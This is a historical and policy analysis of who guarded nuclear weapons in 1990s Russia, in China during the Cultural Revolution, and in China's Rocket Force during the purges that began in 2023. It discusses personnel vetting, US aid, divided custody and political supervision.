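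The designers who knew how to build warheads did not have custody of them. The main evidence about the custodians comes from Bill Moon, who managed American aid to the directorate. His *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability* cites a 2001 Russian television program that described the directorate's situation in the mid-1990s as "catastrophic" and put its officers' pay at no more than $70 a month. At that rate, an officer would have earned $16,800 in twenty years, about the price of a car, and a thief or a foreign agent could have offered that much as a bribe.

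The Christian Science Monitor's *In Poorer Russia, Risk Rises for Nuclear Sites* (1998) described pay arriving up to ten months late, and staff who grew their own food or took second jobs. Housing came with the job, according to Moon, and most of the directorate's people spent their careers at one base. Officers had a reason to stay even without wages because their families could lose their homes if they resigned. But living and working together also meant that whole communities became poor at the same time, including the neighbors best placed to notice that someone had come into money.

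In September 1998 a sailor in the Murmansk region killed seven people aboard a nuclear submarine and locked himself in the compartment that normally held its nuclear weapons. Soon afterward, a sergeant killed two comrades at a complex that handled spent nuclear fuel. Neither man appears to have belonged to the directorate, and military officials called the incidents isolated. Analysts told the newspaper that stress and low morale could lead to fights between guards. This is plausible, but the Americans involved in the killings linked to the Bangor submarine base a decade earlier were paid on time.

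In November 1994 the US Embassy in Moscow reported that the Soviet Union had protected its nuclear materials mainly by isolating specialists and having the secret police restrict everyone's movements. Individual sites had fewer protections than American ones. Once Russians could travel, trade and meet foreigners, custodians whose character had not changed had more opportunities to do harm, and unpaid wages gave them a stronger motive.

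### What the Americans supplied

In December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help the former Soviet republics secure and dismantle their weapons. The law led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which had $400 million in its first year. Much of the program's early help to the directorate was for transport. In January 1995 Colonel General Yevgeny Maslin, who headed the directorate, asked for 150 armored containers to protect warheads from fire and gunfire on rail journeys. A British firm made and delivered them over the next two years, according to the program's official history, *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014).

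Help with vetting came later. In 1997 the directorate asked for a drug and alcohol laboratory at a new training center in Sergiev Posad, north of Moscow. Maslin had decided that parts of the American PRP would be useful for his 30,000 personnel. By the end of the program, Moon writes, the United States had provided the following:

| Type of help | Amount |
|---|---|
| Drug-testing laboratories | 2 |
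| Test cups that screen urine for five types of drugs | 92,200 |
| Polygraph systems | 33 |
| People trained in alcohol testing | 99 |
| People trained to operate polygraphs | 74 |
| People trained to analyze psychological stability | 116 |
| Laboratory experts trained | 6 |

If the directorate had tested all 30,000 people every year, as the US Air Force now does with its certified service members, the cups would have lasted just over three years.

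No total cost for this help seems to be public, but it was probably small. A Russian officer quoted in Interfax's *Psychologists controlling personnel of Russian Defense Ministry's nuclear facilities*, apparently from 2002, said a set of polygraph equipment cost more than $100,000. At that price, 33 sets would have cost more than $3.3 million. By comparison, the Pentagon signed an $83 million contract in September 2002 to improve physical security at eight storage sites.

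American help only partly addressed the danger that had prompted it. Officials had worried that outsiders might exploit unpaid guards, but drug testing could not help a guard feed a family. Paying all 30,000 people $70 a month would have cost about $25 million a year, less than the $45 million the Pentagon committed to a computerized warhead inventory whose computers were still in warehouses in 2003. However, paying a former enemy's nuclear troops would have been hard to defend in Washington or Moscow, and the money might not have reached them through a ministry that was already failing to pay its staff.

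### Learning to work together

Each side was suspicious of the other. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted to count Russia's nuclear weapons and bring them under US control. Some American officials later feared that Russia would use donated polygraphs to hunt for spies. Moon's team therefore supplied commercial models that lacked some features of counterintelligence equipment, and later replaced 15 of them with fairly simple Russian ones.

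Maslin and Roland Lajoie, the American general who ran the program, met regularly, and their staffs spoke by phone almost every week. Harahan attributes much of what followed to the trust between the two men. The two sides exchanged alcohol limits and sample polygraph questions. The Americans described their two-person rule, and the Russians explained that they had a supervisor watch two people during any work on a warhead. The Pentagon eventually released its PRP directive with very few redactions, and the directorate drew on it in writing its own.

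The Russians were especially curious whether the Americans had a test for hangovers, but the Americans had none. American programs used random tests to find people with drinking or drug problems and remove them from nuclear work, whereas the Russian directorate focused on whether someone was fit for the next convoy or guard shift. A person who failed usually lost only that assignment, unless a follow-up investigation found something more serious.

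When the Russians asked for a computerized stress test, the Americans suspected they wanted a magical measure of mental stability. The Americans understood the request only after visiting a field exercise, where the test measured reaction times. People who showed signs of stress could go to a "relaxation" tent to sleep or listen to calming music until they were ready to try again.

Under the Russian approach, people were less likely to hide a weakness than under the American one, because admitting it meant losing a shift rather than a career. However, the Russian approach was worse at finding heavy drinkers who could stay sober before a scheduled mission. Random tests would have helped catch them, but Moon recalls that neither side considered combining the two approaches.

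Some difficulties were mundane. One laboratory needed "standards," carefully diluted drug solutions used to check the equipment. Contract interpreters translated the word as "samples," so the Russians spent more than a year seeking permission to import undiluted drugs.

A visit to the US Navy base at Kings Bay, Georgia, in January 2001 did more lasting damage. Two members of the Russian delegation swapped identity badges to show that even a well-equipped site depends on people, and the American contractor checking badges let both through. When they revealed the trick, guards drew machine guns. The contractor was reprimanded, and the Navy never again invited the directorate to one of its nuclear weapons bases.

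### What auditors could check

American auditors could confirm that the vetting equipment existed, but they could confirm little about how the Russians used it. They checked that the polygraphs and portable alcohol testers were at the locations the directorate had designated, and they inspected the main laboratory when they visited the training center. They could not tell from these checks how many guards had failed a test or whether commanders had excused their friends.

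GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that as of 2003 the Pentagon had visited only two of the directorate's warhead sites, both for demonstrations. GAO staff saw the laboratory, but they had only Pentagon officials' word that the Russians were using the equipment and took reliability seriously. The Russian officer quoted by Interfax said service members could refuse a polygraph, but that "rejection is also a result," and anyone who refused was usually offered a different post. He also claimed the system ensured "100 percent reliability," which no vetting system can do.

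Fences were easier to check. Congress wanted proof that Russia was installing the fencing the United States had bought, but the Russian General Staff would not let Americans near the warheads. So the two sides agreed to keep a camera in a jointly sealed box some distance from a storage site. During an audit, an American would open the box and hand the camera to a Russian officer, who would photograph the fence and bring the camera back. By spring 2002 the Russian defense ministry said it had installed 42 of the 123 kilometers of fencing, but it still had not told the Pentagon where.

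Access improved after an agreement in February 2003. Between then and 2012, American teams visited many of the directorate's sites, sometimes after riding for hours in a van with covered windows, as Moon told Scripps News. The Russian Navy had been more open from the start, perhaps because the Department of Energy's teams were civilian. By January 2003 the department had improved security at 33 naval warhead sites and visited 24 of them.

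### Why no warhead is known to be missing

Outsiders could not count Russia's warheads, so they cannot be certain that none went missing. In 2003, unclassified American estimates of the total still ranged from 18,000 to 25,000. Russia had also limited the planned computer inventory to warheads awaiting dismantlement, which excluded its operational arsenal. But a stolen warhead would probably have surfaced in the decades since, through an arrest, a threat or an attempted sale.

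Foreign money may have kept some scientists from selling what they knew, but it does not explain why guards stole nothing in the mid-1990s, because most of the help for them had not arrived. Americans tend to favor foreign money as the explanation, and the National Security Archive gives the Nunn-Lugar program much of the credit. The strongest evidence for this view is that some scientists lived only or mostly on American money at critical times, according to *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The directorate, by contrast, did not ask for its first drug laboratory until 1997. As of early 2003, the Pentagon had not installed its full set of security improvements at any storage site, and the Department of Energy had done so at one that the directorate shared with the Navy. The armored containers and better railcars came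 earlier and probably did more to protect warheads in the worst years.

Consolidation also helped, since fewer sites need fewer guards and fences. By the end of 1996 Russia had moved the warheads left in other republics back to its own territory. But moving the warheads temporarily increased the danger, and Pentagon officials considered them most vulnerable when crews transferred them between trains and trucks.

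The custodians already had professional pride and close communities when the money ran out. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, described them to Scripps News as responsible, professional and "not really ideological." They had known one another for years and would have noticed a stranger or odd behavior. The directorate also remained selective. Colonel General Igor Valynkin, who succeeded Maslin, reportedly interviewed every new candidate, and the Christian Science Monitor reported in 1998 that the directorate's chief had turned down 8 of 30 graduates.

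Along with the custodians' pride, security rules helped prevent theft. A thief would have needed accomplices to get past the three-person rule, and the directorate kept train crews apart from site guards to prevent collusion. It even wanted bulletproof glass between them when they exchanged custody documents at rail transfer points. These divisions cost little to maintain and did not depend on staff being paid.

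Luck could explain a decade without a lost warhead. If Russia had a 10% chance of losing a warhead each year, it would have had a 35% chance of getting through ten years without a loss (0.9¹⁰). At 25% a year, the chance would have been about 6%. Ten years without a loss is therefore good evidence against Cheney's 250 lost warheads, but weak evidence that the system was safe. US intelligence agencies were also cautious in February 2002, judging Russia's control of its weapons "adequate" but saying that falling military funding had "stressed" the system, according to Bleek's *Report Evaluates Russian Nuclear Weapons Security*.

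Professional habits and divided custody were in place before the aid arrived, so they probably explain most of the record in the worst years. Vetting may have helped by selecting people who could endure hardship, but officials could not have used it to predict how many years those people would tolerate without proper pay.

### After the Americans left

The Pentagon's reliability project formally ended in August 2005, when the directorate received its last 5,000 test cups and took full responsibility, according to *Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (National Academies Press). American maintenance and spare parts continued until 2013, when Vladimir Putin let the broader agreement expire. He complained that the Americans had not reciprocated Russia's site visits. The badge trick at Kings Bay was one reason they had not. Separate cooperation on nuclear materials ended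 in late 2014, according to HSToday. GAO reported that by 2020, US law generally barred the agency responsible for that work from funding nuclear security in Russia.

Moon writes that the directorate hired the specialists the Americans had trained and kept the vetting program going after 2013. Russian sources add little. Verkhovtsev's account dates from 2011, before the aid ended, and the directorate's 2026 recruiting leaflet leaves out how often it tests people and what happens to those who fail. Moon told Scripps News that the directorate's staff had not been free to speak to Americans since the visits ended.

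The war in Ukraine may have put new pressure on the guards. In 2022 a video on social media appeared to show the directorate moving equipment by rail. Moon thought Russia might be taking trucks and weapons from the troops who protect warhead shipments and sending them to the front. Other observers thought the train was a nuclear signal from Putin or part of preparations for an exercise.

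## Who controlled China's nuclear weapons during the Cultural Revolution?

China's nuclear workers in the late 1960s were well paid but lost the state's trust, the reverse of what happened to Russia's nuclear custodians in the 1990s. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that the Chinese workers earned several times as much as physicists outside the program and could buy rationed luxury liquor. Within a few years, most of the senior ones had become political suspects.

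China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. In May 1966 Mao Zedong, who led the ruling Communist Party, called for the removal of "revisionists," officials who had supposedly strayed from socialism. Young militants known as Red Guards began attacking them. In February 1967 CIA analysts concluded that this Cultural Revolution was primarily a purge, according to the agency's *Mao's Cultural Revolution III*. The purge soon spread to the army, as China was deploying its first nuclear missiles, the medium-range DF-2. That deployment began in the fall of 1966, and US intelligence missed it, according to the National Security Archive.

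The purge also reached the few politicians who controlled the weapons. When bad weather threatened the 1964 test, Premier Zhou Enlai agreed to a delay and sent the new dates to eight senior leaders for approval, according to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a book by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel. By the end of 1971 Mao had purged five of the eight, and a sixth, Defense Minister Lin Biao, had died in a plane crash after a power struggle with Mao. That left only Mao and Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the weapons program.

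### Who held the warheads

The most detailed account of Chinese custody is Mark Stokes's chapter in the volume edited by Sokolski and Tertrais. From 1964, a military unit called 22 Base stored the warheads in Qinghai province, near Factory 221, the secret plant that built them. The academy that designed them moved its headquarters there from Beijing in 1965, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). 22 Base answered to the military's science commission until 1979. Neither the air force nor the Second Artillery, the missile force that China founded in July 1966, controlled the warheads in peacetime.

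In China, as in the Soviet Union, a missile commander who wanted to fire a nuclear weapon without orders would first have had to get a warhead from another organization. Stokes argues that the Cultural Revolution shaped China's cautious storage system. It may have persuaded the leadership to continue storing warheads and missiles separately, but it cannot have been the original reason, because they were already stored that way.

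22 Base also seems to have had steady leadership. Its political commissar, the party's representative in the unit, kept the post until 1979. Much less is known about what happened to the base's ordinary staff.

### The missile test of October 1966

On October 27, 1966, China fired a DF-2 carrying a live 12-kiloton warhead from Gansu province into western Xinjiang. The missile flew over populated areas, and the warhead exploded as planned.

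Stokes writes that the Second Artillery conducted the test "inspired by radical calls to accelerate the nuclear weapons program," and that the test appeared to some to be unauthorized. If so, a military unit setting off a nuclear weapon over its own country would have been a worse failure of control than any in the American or Soviet record.

*Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki 2015), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, disputes this version. It challenges a recent case study of Chinese nuclear command that supports its claim with a single source, a 1985 article by Nie in the magazine *Beijing Review*. Kulacki does not name the study, but it is almost certainly Stokes's, which cites the same article at the same point in the argument.

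According to Kulacki, Nie's article describes a careful process that ended with Mao and Zhou authorizing the test. Chinese histories date the decision to a meeting that Zhou chaired on March 11, 1966, two months before Mao's call to remove revisionists and almost four months before the Second Artillery existed. Zhou told the meeting that the worst outcome would be a crime against the Chinese people, and those present left without applauding. They accepted the risk because American or Soviet fighters could easily intercept China's bombers and China had no open ocean for such a test.

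Fravel's account puts the plan even earlier. Soon after the first test in 1964, Zhou told the program's managers to expect an air-dropped bomb in 1965, a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. China tested all three in the planned years. Zhou announced this schedule well over a year before the Red Guards existed, so they cannot have inspired it.

The test was almost certainly authorized, although some radicals may have welcomed it. The only source Stokes cites for the claim that it was unauthorized contradicts that claim, and the test fits a published sequence of decisions. The Chinese histories should be read with some caution, as Kulacki concedes, because the archives are closed and the party has reasons to present its program as orderly.

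The claim that the test was unauthorized grew stronger as others repeated it. Stokes wrote only that the test appeared unauthorized "to some." Peter Feaver, summarizing Stokes's findings in the same volume, called it "possibly unauthorized." By November 2014, an American journalist quoted by Kulacki was saying that members of the Red Guards had launched the missile themselves.

The warheads were probably in more danger from Red Guards on the railway than at the launch site. Red Guards were commandeering trains all over China, and managers in Qinghai feared they would take the one due to carry the warheads to the test. A crowd that seized that train would have had custody of nuclear warheads, perhaps unknowingly. The managers called Zhou and begged for protection. Nie also obtained an order from Zhou banning political posters, public denunciations and mass protests inside the nuclear complex.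 Kulacki writes that the leaders worried radicals would delay the test, whereas Stokes thought radicals had hurried it.

### Soldiers take over the factory

Zhou's order did not keep politics out of the complex. According to Stokes, engineers at Factory 221 had split into rival factions in September 1966. In January 1967 Mao's nephew, Mao Yuanxin, led radicals from a military institute in Harbin who tried to seize nuclear facilities. Nie ordered them intercepted. Guards who met the group on their own would have had to choose between letting Mao's nephew in, which would have broken the security rules, and turning him away, which could have looked like defiance of Mao.

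The next month, a radical faction from the factory helped occupy the offices of Qinghai's main newspaper in the provincial capital, Xining. On February 23 troops seized the building, killing 169 civilians and injuring 178. On March 5 Zhou, at Nie's urging, authorized martial law in the province and put the army in control of Factory 221. Jia Qianrui, a general who had surveyed possible sites for storing warheads in 1958, headed the five-member committee that enforced it. The hydrogen bomb test went ahead that June.

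Martial law probably protected the weapons, but it also weakened the separation between organizations, because the military already held the finished warheads and now controlled the plant that made them.

### The reported threat from Xinjiang

China tested its nuclear weapons at Lop Nur, in the far western region of Xinjiang. Wang Enmao was Xinjiang's top leader before the Cultural Revolution and was prominent again by late 1981, according to *Xinjiang and Wang Enmao* (2009). Power there was unusually divided. 记忆 (2011) ("Memory"), a Chinese journal about the Cultural Revolution, describes three separate but connected systems: the regional government, the military region, and a production and construction corps.

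Wang commanded the military region. Stokes writes that in February 1967 Wang threatened to take over the test base by force if Mao did not restrain the Red Guards, but gives no source for the claim. In the same volume, Tertrais dates the threat to around December 1966, calls it "indirect," and says only that Wang "is believed" to have made it, apparently based on a 1987 book by the nonproliferation specialist Leonard Spector. In a later chapter, Gregory Giles writes that several senior officers warned Mao that they would seize production sites too.

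Stokes's date is at least plausible. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* quotes Mao telling an Albanian visitor in October 1968 that "all under the heaven was great chaos" when they last met, in February 1967. But general chaos is not evidence of a particular threat. Wang may well have warned Beijing that troops might enter the base. Soldiers at the gates would have looked much the same whether he was offering to defend the base from Red Guards or planning to hold it hostage, so it is hard to know which he meant without the wording of any such warning.

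If Wang had taken Lop Nur, he might have captured a device that had arrived for testing, but not the stockpile, which was in Qinghai. Tertrais also suggests that threats to the site led China to rush a test in December 1967, with a disappointing result. Wang's reported threat came at least ten months earlier, so it does little to explain the hurry.

### Lin Biao and the move to the mountains

By 1969 Jia had begun moving the main warhead store to Taibai County, a mountainous part of Shaanxi province farther from the Soviet border. Stokes suggests that the leadership may have wanted to get the warheads away from the unrest at the factory or out of range of a Soviet attack, but says there is too little information to be sure. Planners had already listed Taibai as a possible site in 1958, so the unrest may explain the timing of the move better than the choice of site.

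On October 18, 1969, Lin Biao put the armed forces on higher alert, apparently without Mao's approval. The order sent 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 planes and 600 vessels away from their bases, according to an official Chinese magazine cited by the South China Morning Post. The stated reason was the danger of a Soviet attack, but Mao was furious.

Stokes comments that any move to take control of nuclear weapons "may have been a disturbing prospect" for Mao. Feaver's chapter overstates this comment, claiming that Mao interpreted Lin's order as such a move. Neither source gives evidence that Lin tried to obtain warheads. Controlling the missile units would not have been enough to get them, because 22 Base held the stockpile.

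### Purging the people who knew the work

Army control did not protect the people at Factory 221 from political persecution. In 1969 investigators there began a campaign to "clean up" the staff's class backgrounds and announced that they had uncovered a major counterrevolutionary group. Yin (2021), in *The Agony of Jinyintan*, describes what followed. Yin, a former police official in Qinghai, relies for the figures on an article published in China in 2010:

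| Persecution at Factory 221 over two years | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Employees persecuted | More than 4,000 |
| Injured or disabled | More than 310 |
| Suicides | More than 40 |
| Executions | 5 |
| Workshop and department managers investigated and persecuted | More than 80% |
| Senior and mid-level scientists and technicians investigated and persecuted | 90% |

The site had up to 30,000 scientists, workers and guards at its peak, according to *Where China built its bomb*, a newspaper article reposted by MCLC. The campaign fell most heavily on the people who knew most about the weapons. Zhao gives nearly the same percentages, possibly from the same original source, and adds that persecutors killed the base's director, Wu Jilin.

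Investigators also detained the physicist Wei Shijie and many of his colleagues, and accused them of belonging to secret assassination and sabotage groups that did not exist. Wei described this in an autobiographical novel. Zhao could not confirm some of the novel's events, including a serious radiation accident in Beijing, but found that the main ones closely match the historical record.

Accusing almost everyone does little to help find a real saboteur. Suppose one senior scientist in a thousand was a saboteur, and investigators accused 90% of the senior scientists, including every saboteur. About 1.1 in a thousand of the accused would then have been saboteurs, so an accused scientist would have been only about 11% more likely to be one than a senior scientist chosen at random.

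Many of these people had not changed since officials first approved them. In the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was an ally, Soviet experts approved the factory's site and Chinese specialists trained with them. By 1966 this help had made the whole plant politically suspect, and engineers could not undo their training.

Local herders had already seen an officially approved activity become grounds for suspicion. County officials near the factory site had organized young men into armed teams to hunt wolves. According to Yin, police arrested 734 people in 1958, including 631 team members, for supposedly plotting a rebellion under cover of hunting. Some county officials objected that the county had set up the teams. Their superiors criticized them as "rightists" and soon transferred them, which would have discouraged others from correcting the mistake.

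Senior security officials were not safe either. Wang Zhao, a former deputy minister of public security, became governor of Qinghai and cleared many people of false charges. He died under persecution in 1970, and the party restored his reputation in 1979.

The investigators at Factory 221 removed competent people because the party's idea of loyalty had changed, whereas an American commander who removes someone from nuclear duty is supposed to cite a change in that person's health, conduct or judgment. Watching the staff more closely could not have prevented these removals and might have supplied more material for accusations. Factory 221 already had its own police bureau, secret inspection of mail, and separate routes to work for different units. Staff could not discuss their jobs with other units, so few colleagues could have vouched for what an accused person had been doing.

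The invented sabotage plots probably made the work less safe. A technician who found a faulty part, or had damaged one by accident, had good reason to fear being charged with sabotage for reporting it. China is not known to have lost a warhead or had an accidental nuclear explosion in these years, but with the archives closed it is impossible to tell how many smaller faults people hid. The Chinese military still relies on party committees and political commissars to vet its officers, although under a far more stable leadership than in the 1960s.

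## Why did China's party supervision fail to keep its missile force clean?

China renamed its missile force the Rocket Force at the end of 2015. The Communist Party has since purged all four of the force's past commanders, according to *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS. The commanders rose in much calmer times than the scientists at Factory 221, and throughout their careers they worked beside political officers whose duties included checking their reliability.

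### Who watches a missile brigade

A nuclear missile brigade has two leaders. The commander runs training and operations. A political commissar, usually of the same rank, is responsible for morale, discipline and loyalty to the party, and must normally co-sign important orders. Commanders and commissars follow separate career tracks that both reach the top of the military.

The brigade's party committee makes major decisions, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. It decides on junior appointments and recommends officers for higher posts to the committee above it, so an ambitious captain needs the goodwill of both leaders.

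A political department keeps personnel files, looks into officers' backgrounds and relatives, runs political study sessions and writes the assessments that the committee reads. At the national level, the Political Work Department handles appointments for the Central Military Commission, the supreme command, which China's leader Xi Jinping chairs.

Discipline inspectors investigate officers suspected of corruption or of breaking party rules. They used to work mostly inside the political departments. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) explains that Xi broke up the General Political Department in 2015 and 2016. Political officers, the military legal system and the inspectors were then each supposed to give Xi information separately.

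On paper, this is closer supervision than an American missile officer gets. A squadron commander at Malmstrom had no colleague of equal rank whose job was to watch for disloyalty.

### Launch crews and warhead custodians

China appears to have published nothing like the American PRP manual, so outsiders know little about how it selects launch crews and warhead custodians. Its conscription rules set stricter political checks for recruits to especially sensitive units, which probably include nuclear ones. Commissars are also supposed to know about their soldiers' family troubles and state of mind, so they have a chance to notice distress. But a soldier who is depressed or drinking would have to confide in the officer who also judges his politics.

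Custody of China's warheads is less divided than it was in the 1960s. In 1979 the missile force took over the warhead storage unit, 22 Base, now called Base 67. Warheads and missiles still belong to different bases, but both answer to the same commander, commissar and party committee. A corrupt Rocket Force commander therefore already has authority over the people who store the warheads, whereas a corrupt Soviet missile general would have needed help from the 12th Main Directorate to get one.

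New missiles may further reduce the separation between warheads and missiles. In its December 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles (summarized in Erickson 2025, *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up*). The Pentagon thinks China intends to launch these missiles in a counterstrike before incoming warheads explode. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Nobody could fetch a warhead from a mountain store in that time, so missiles on such an alert would have to carry their warheads already. Safety would then depend more on codes and on the crews.

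### From the missile force to the high command

On July 31, 2023, Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, and its commissar, Xu Zhongbo. Li and his deputy Liu Guangbin had disappeared from public view months earlier, according to The China Project's *A purge at the highest ranks of China's missile forces*. South China Morning Post's *China names General Wang Houbin as new PLA Rocket Force chief* cited military sources who said that Li and other senior commanders were under investigation. By August 2024 the party had removed at least eight of the force's current and former generals, including two more deputy commanders, a former chief of staff and a head of equipment.

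Xu Zhongbo had been responsible for the force's political reliability. No charge against him appears to be public, so it is unclear whether he took part in the corruption, overlooked it or reported it to superiors who did nothing.

Xi brought in outsiders to replace both men. The new commander, Wang Houbin, came from the navy and the new commissar, Xu Xisheng, from the air force. Neither owed his career to the missile force, which should have made it easier for them to clean it up. But Wang fell too:

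| Rocket Force commander | In post | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Fenghe | Until 2017 | Suspended death sentence for taking bribes, May 2026 |
| Zhou Yaning | 2017–2022 | Removed in the purge that began in 2023 |
| Li Yuchao | 2022–2023 | Replaced in July 2023, then purged |
| Wang Houbin | From July 2023 | Expelled from the party and the military, October 2025 |

The party has not published when or where Wang committed his alleged crimes, so his case does not prove that the missile force corrupted him. He may already have been corrupt when he came from the navy. Erickson points out that General He Weidong presided over Wang's promotion ceremony, and that Defense Minister Li Shangfu and Admiral Miao Hua, the head of the Political Work Department, attended. The party later removed all three.

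China removed Li Shangfu as defense minister in October 2023. From 2017 to 2022, he had run the department that approved the military's weapons purchases. In May 2026, a military court gave suspended death sentences to Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe. Wei had accepted bribes, and Li had both accepted and offered them, according to Xinhua's *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft* (2026).

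Investigators also targeted the companies that supplied the force. They detained at least five defense industry leaders, including the head of China's largest missile manufacturer. They also investigated former division chiefs at the China National Nuclear Corporation and the former heads of two of its subsidiaries. In August 2026 a court sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of the agency that oversees the defense industry, to ten years in jail, according to China Daily's *Ex-defense official sentenced to 10 years in jail for bribery* (2026).

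The purge widened after June 2024, when Xi told senior officers at a conference in Yan'an to remove the conditions that breed corruption. Wuthnow analyzed the careers of 43 purged officers whom the Pentagon had listed. Of the 15 purged before the conference, 13 had ties to the Rocket Force or the equipment department. Of the 25 purged between then and December 2025, 21 came from other parts of the military. (The dates for the other three officers are unclear.) The 21 included Miao Hua, whose department managed appointments. The party also expelled He Hongjun, another leader of that department.

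In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Zhang Youxia, the military's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. The party expelled both in September, according to China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). At a meeting that ended on October 29, the party's Central Committee confirmed the removal of 34 of its members and alternates, 16 of them after military investigations. 星島日報's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) lists their names. Those removed included a civilian, Yu Jianfeng, the head of the nuclear corporation, who had been missing from public events since January 2025.

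By late 2026 the seven-member Central Military Commission had only two active members, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who joined the party's Politburo in October. WYSU (2026) reported that a new commission is likely in the fall of 2027. The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* counted only six active full generals in the military in July, up from four. None of the six leads the Rocket Force, whose commander normally holds that rank.

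Before Zhang Shengmin became the military's chief discipline inspector, he headed the missile force's political department, so his staff probably kept the files of several officers whom the party later purged. There is no public evidence that he did anything wrong, but even a clean and capable head of that department evidently could not prevent the corruption that followed.

### Graft, leaks or factions

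Corrupt contracts are the best supported explanation for the Rocket Force. The Pentagon estimates that China's operational warheads grew from the low 200s around 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. The force also built three new silo fields. Contractors were doing expensive work quickly and in secret, and few outsiders could check the prices or the quality of the concrete. In July 2023 the military announced an investigation into weapons purchases going back to 2017, the year Li Shangfu took over the equipment department. The Pentagon's 2024 report suggested that the dismissals might be connected to fraud in silo construction.

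An officer can be guilty of bribery and still be purged partly for other reasons. If most senior officers took bribes, Xi could have removed almost any of them on genuine evidence, and he may have chosen whom to remove for political reasons.

In 2023 there were also rumors that officers had leaked secrets about the force to foreigners, but these have much less support. The published convictions of Wei and Li are for bribery alone, although a military court could keep a spying charge secret.

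Many analysts see the purges as a struggle between factions, particularly between Zhang Youxia and a group around He Weidong and Miao Hua. Wuthnow found that 18 of the 43 purged officers had served with He Weidong or in the same region at the same time, and that ten had a similar tie to Miao. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because if about 40% of the generals who kept their jobs had also served near He Weidong, 18 out of 43 would not be evidence of a faction. Wuthnow's other findings count against the theory more directly, since only four of the 43 had served in the army group where the supposed faction began, and He Weidong's former commissar kept his job.

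Wuthnow concludes that Xi mainly wanted a military ready to fight by 2027, and that the missile scandal led him to look for problems elsewhere. Lin and colleagues give politics more weight, citing the military newspaper's accusation that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority. Both views could be right about different people. Contracts explain the first removals in the missile force well, but the fall of Zhang, a longtime associate of Xi, is easier to explain if Xi had come to see him as too powerful.

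### Water in the missiles

The best-known claims about the purge come from a January 2024 Bloomberg article, which reported that US intelligence had learned of missiles filled with water instead of fuel and of silos in western China whose lids did not work properly. The article relied on unnamed sources, and the US government has not published the evidence.

The claim that missiles were filled with water instead of fuel is hard to believe for most of the force. The new silos hold solid-fuel missiles, whose fuel is a firm, rubbery mass cast inside the missile that nobody could swap for water. Older liquid-fuel missiles could have held water, but crews probably leave their tanks empty until they prepare to launch. The Chinese expression for adding water also means padding or faking something, so a source may have been speaking figuratively.

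Faulty lids are more plausible, because cutting corners on steel or concrete is a common fraud among builders. The Pentagon believes China has since loaded more than 100 silos, which suggests that the lids were never a widespread problem or that engineers have repaired them.

China has also shown that some of its missiles work. In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired a missile about 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific, and that December the military launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. These tests are weak evidence about the missiles in the silos. Even if one missile in five were defective, three launches in a row would all succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Commanders could also have picked missiles they trusted.

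### Disruption now, a stronger force later

In its December 2025 report, as Erickson summarizes it, the Pentagon judged that the purges might leave the military less ready for a while but could make it better in the long run. Outsiders can partly check the evidence for disruption. Of 52 key military posts that Lin and colleagues examined in February 2026, 11 had a regular holder, 23 had an acting or interim one, and 12 appeared vacant. They found no information about the other six.

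Large exercises suffered more than daily operations. In 2024 the military began two major exercises around Taiwan within four days of the events that prompted them. In 2025 it took 19 days to begin one in April and 12 days to begin another in December. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. Political leaders may have had their own reasons to wait, and four exercises near Taiwan are too few to establish a trend. These figures also don't directly measure how well the nuclear units could do their jobs.

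The case that the purge will eventually strengthen the force is that investigators have removed bad officers, corrected faulty work and frightened others into honesty. The Rocket Force continued to load silos and test missiles during the purge, so it cannot have been paralyzed. Xi visited one of its brigades in October 2024, which suggests he is taking a personal interest in the repairs.

However, the benefits depend on the new officers being more honest than the ones they replace, and the record so far is discouraging. Of the 35 officers whom Xi promoted to full general or admiral from 2020 onward, Lin and colleagues count 29 as purged or possibly purged. They infer many of the possible cases from absences at meetings, and some absent officers may have been ill. Even so, Xi's personal approval was clearly a poor guarantee of honesty. Wuthnow adds that Xi cannot know whether inspectors have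 found all the problems, which could make him more cautious about using the military.

### Why the watchers did not help

The party created political officers mainly to keep the military obedient, and it could argue that its supervision achieved this, since there is no public evidence that any Rocket Force officer tried to take a warhead or refused an order. But a general who takes bribes can be blackmailed by anyone who finds out, and his leaders may not learn which of his missiles work until there is a war.

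The party officials who supervised the missile force had strong reasons to overlook misconduct. A commissar sits on the same party committee as the commander, shares credit for the unit's results and depends on the same superiors for his next post. As at Malmstrom, reporting also gets harder the longer he has kept silent. The political department's staff are in an even weaker position because they work for the commissar.

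Some supervisors probably also sold promotions. Xi's earlier purge, from 2012 to 2015, mainly targeted political commissars, and Wuthnow connects this with corruption in the personnel system. Where officers pay for promotion, the people who keep the files and recommend candidates are well placed to collect the money. An officer who has bought a post has a reason to recover the cost, and a service building hundreds of silos offers many opportunities to do so.

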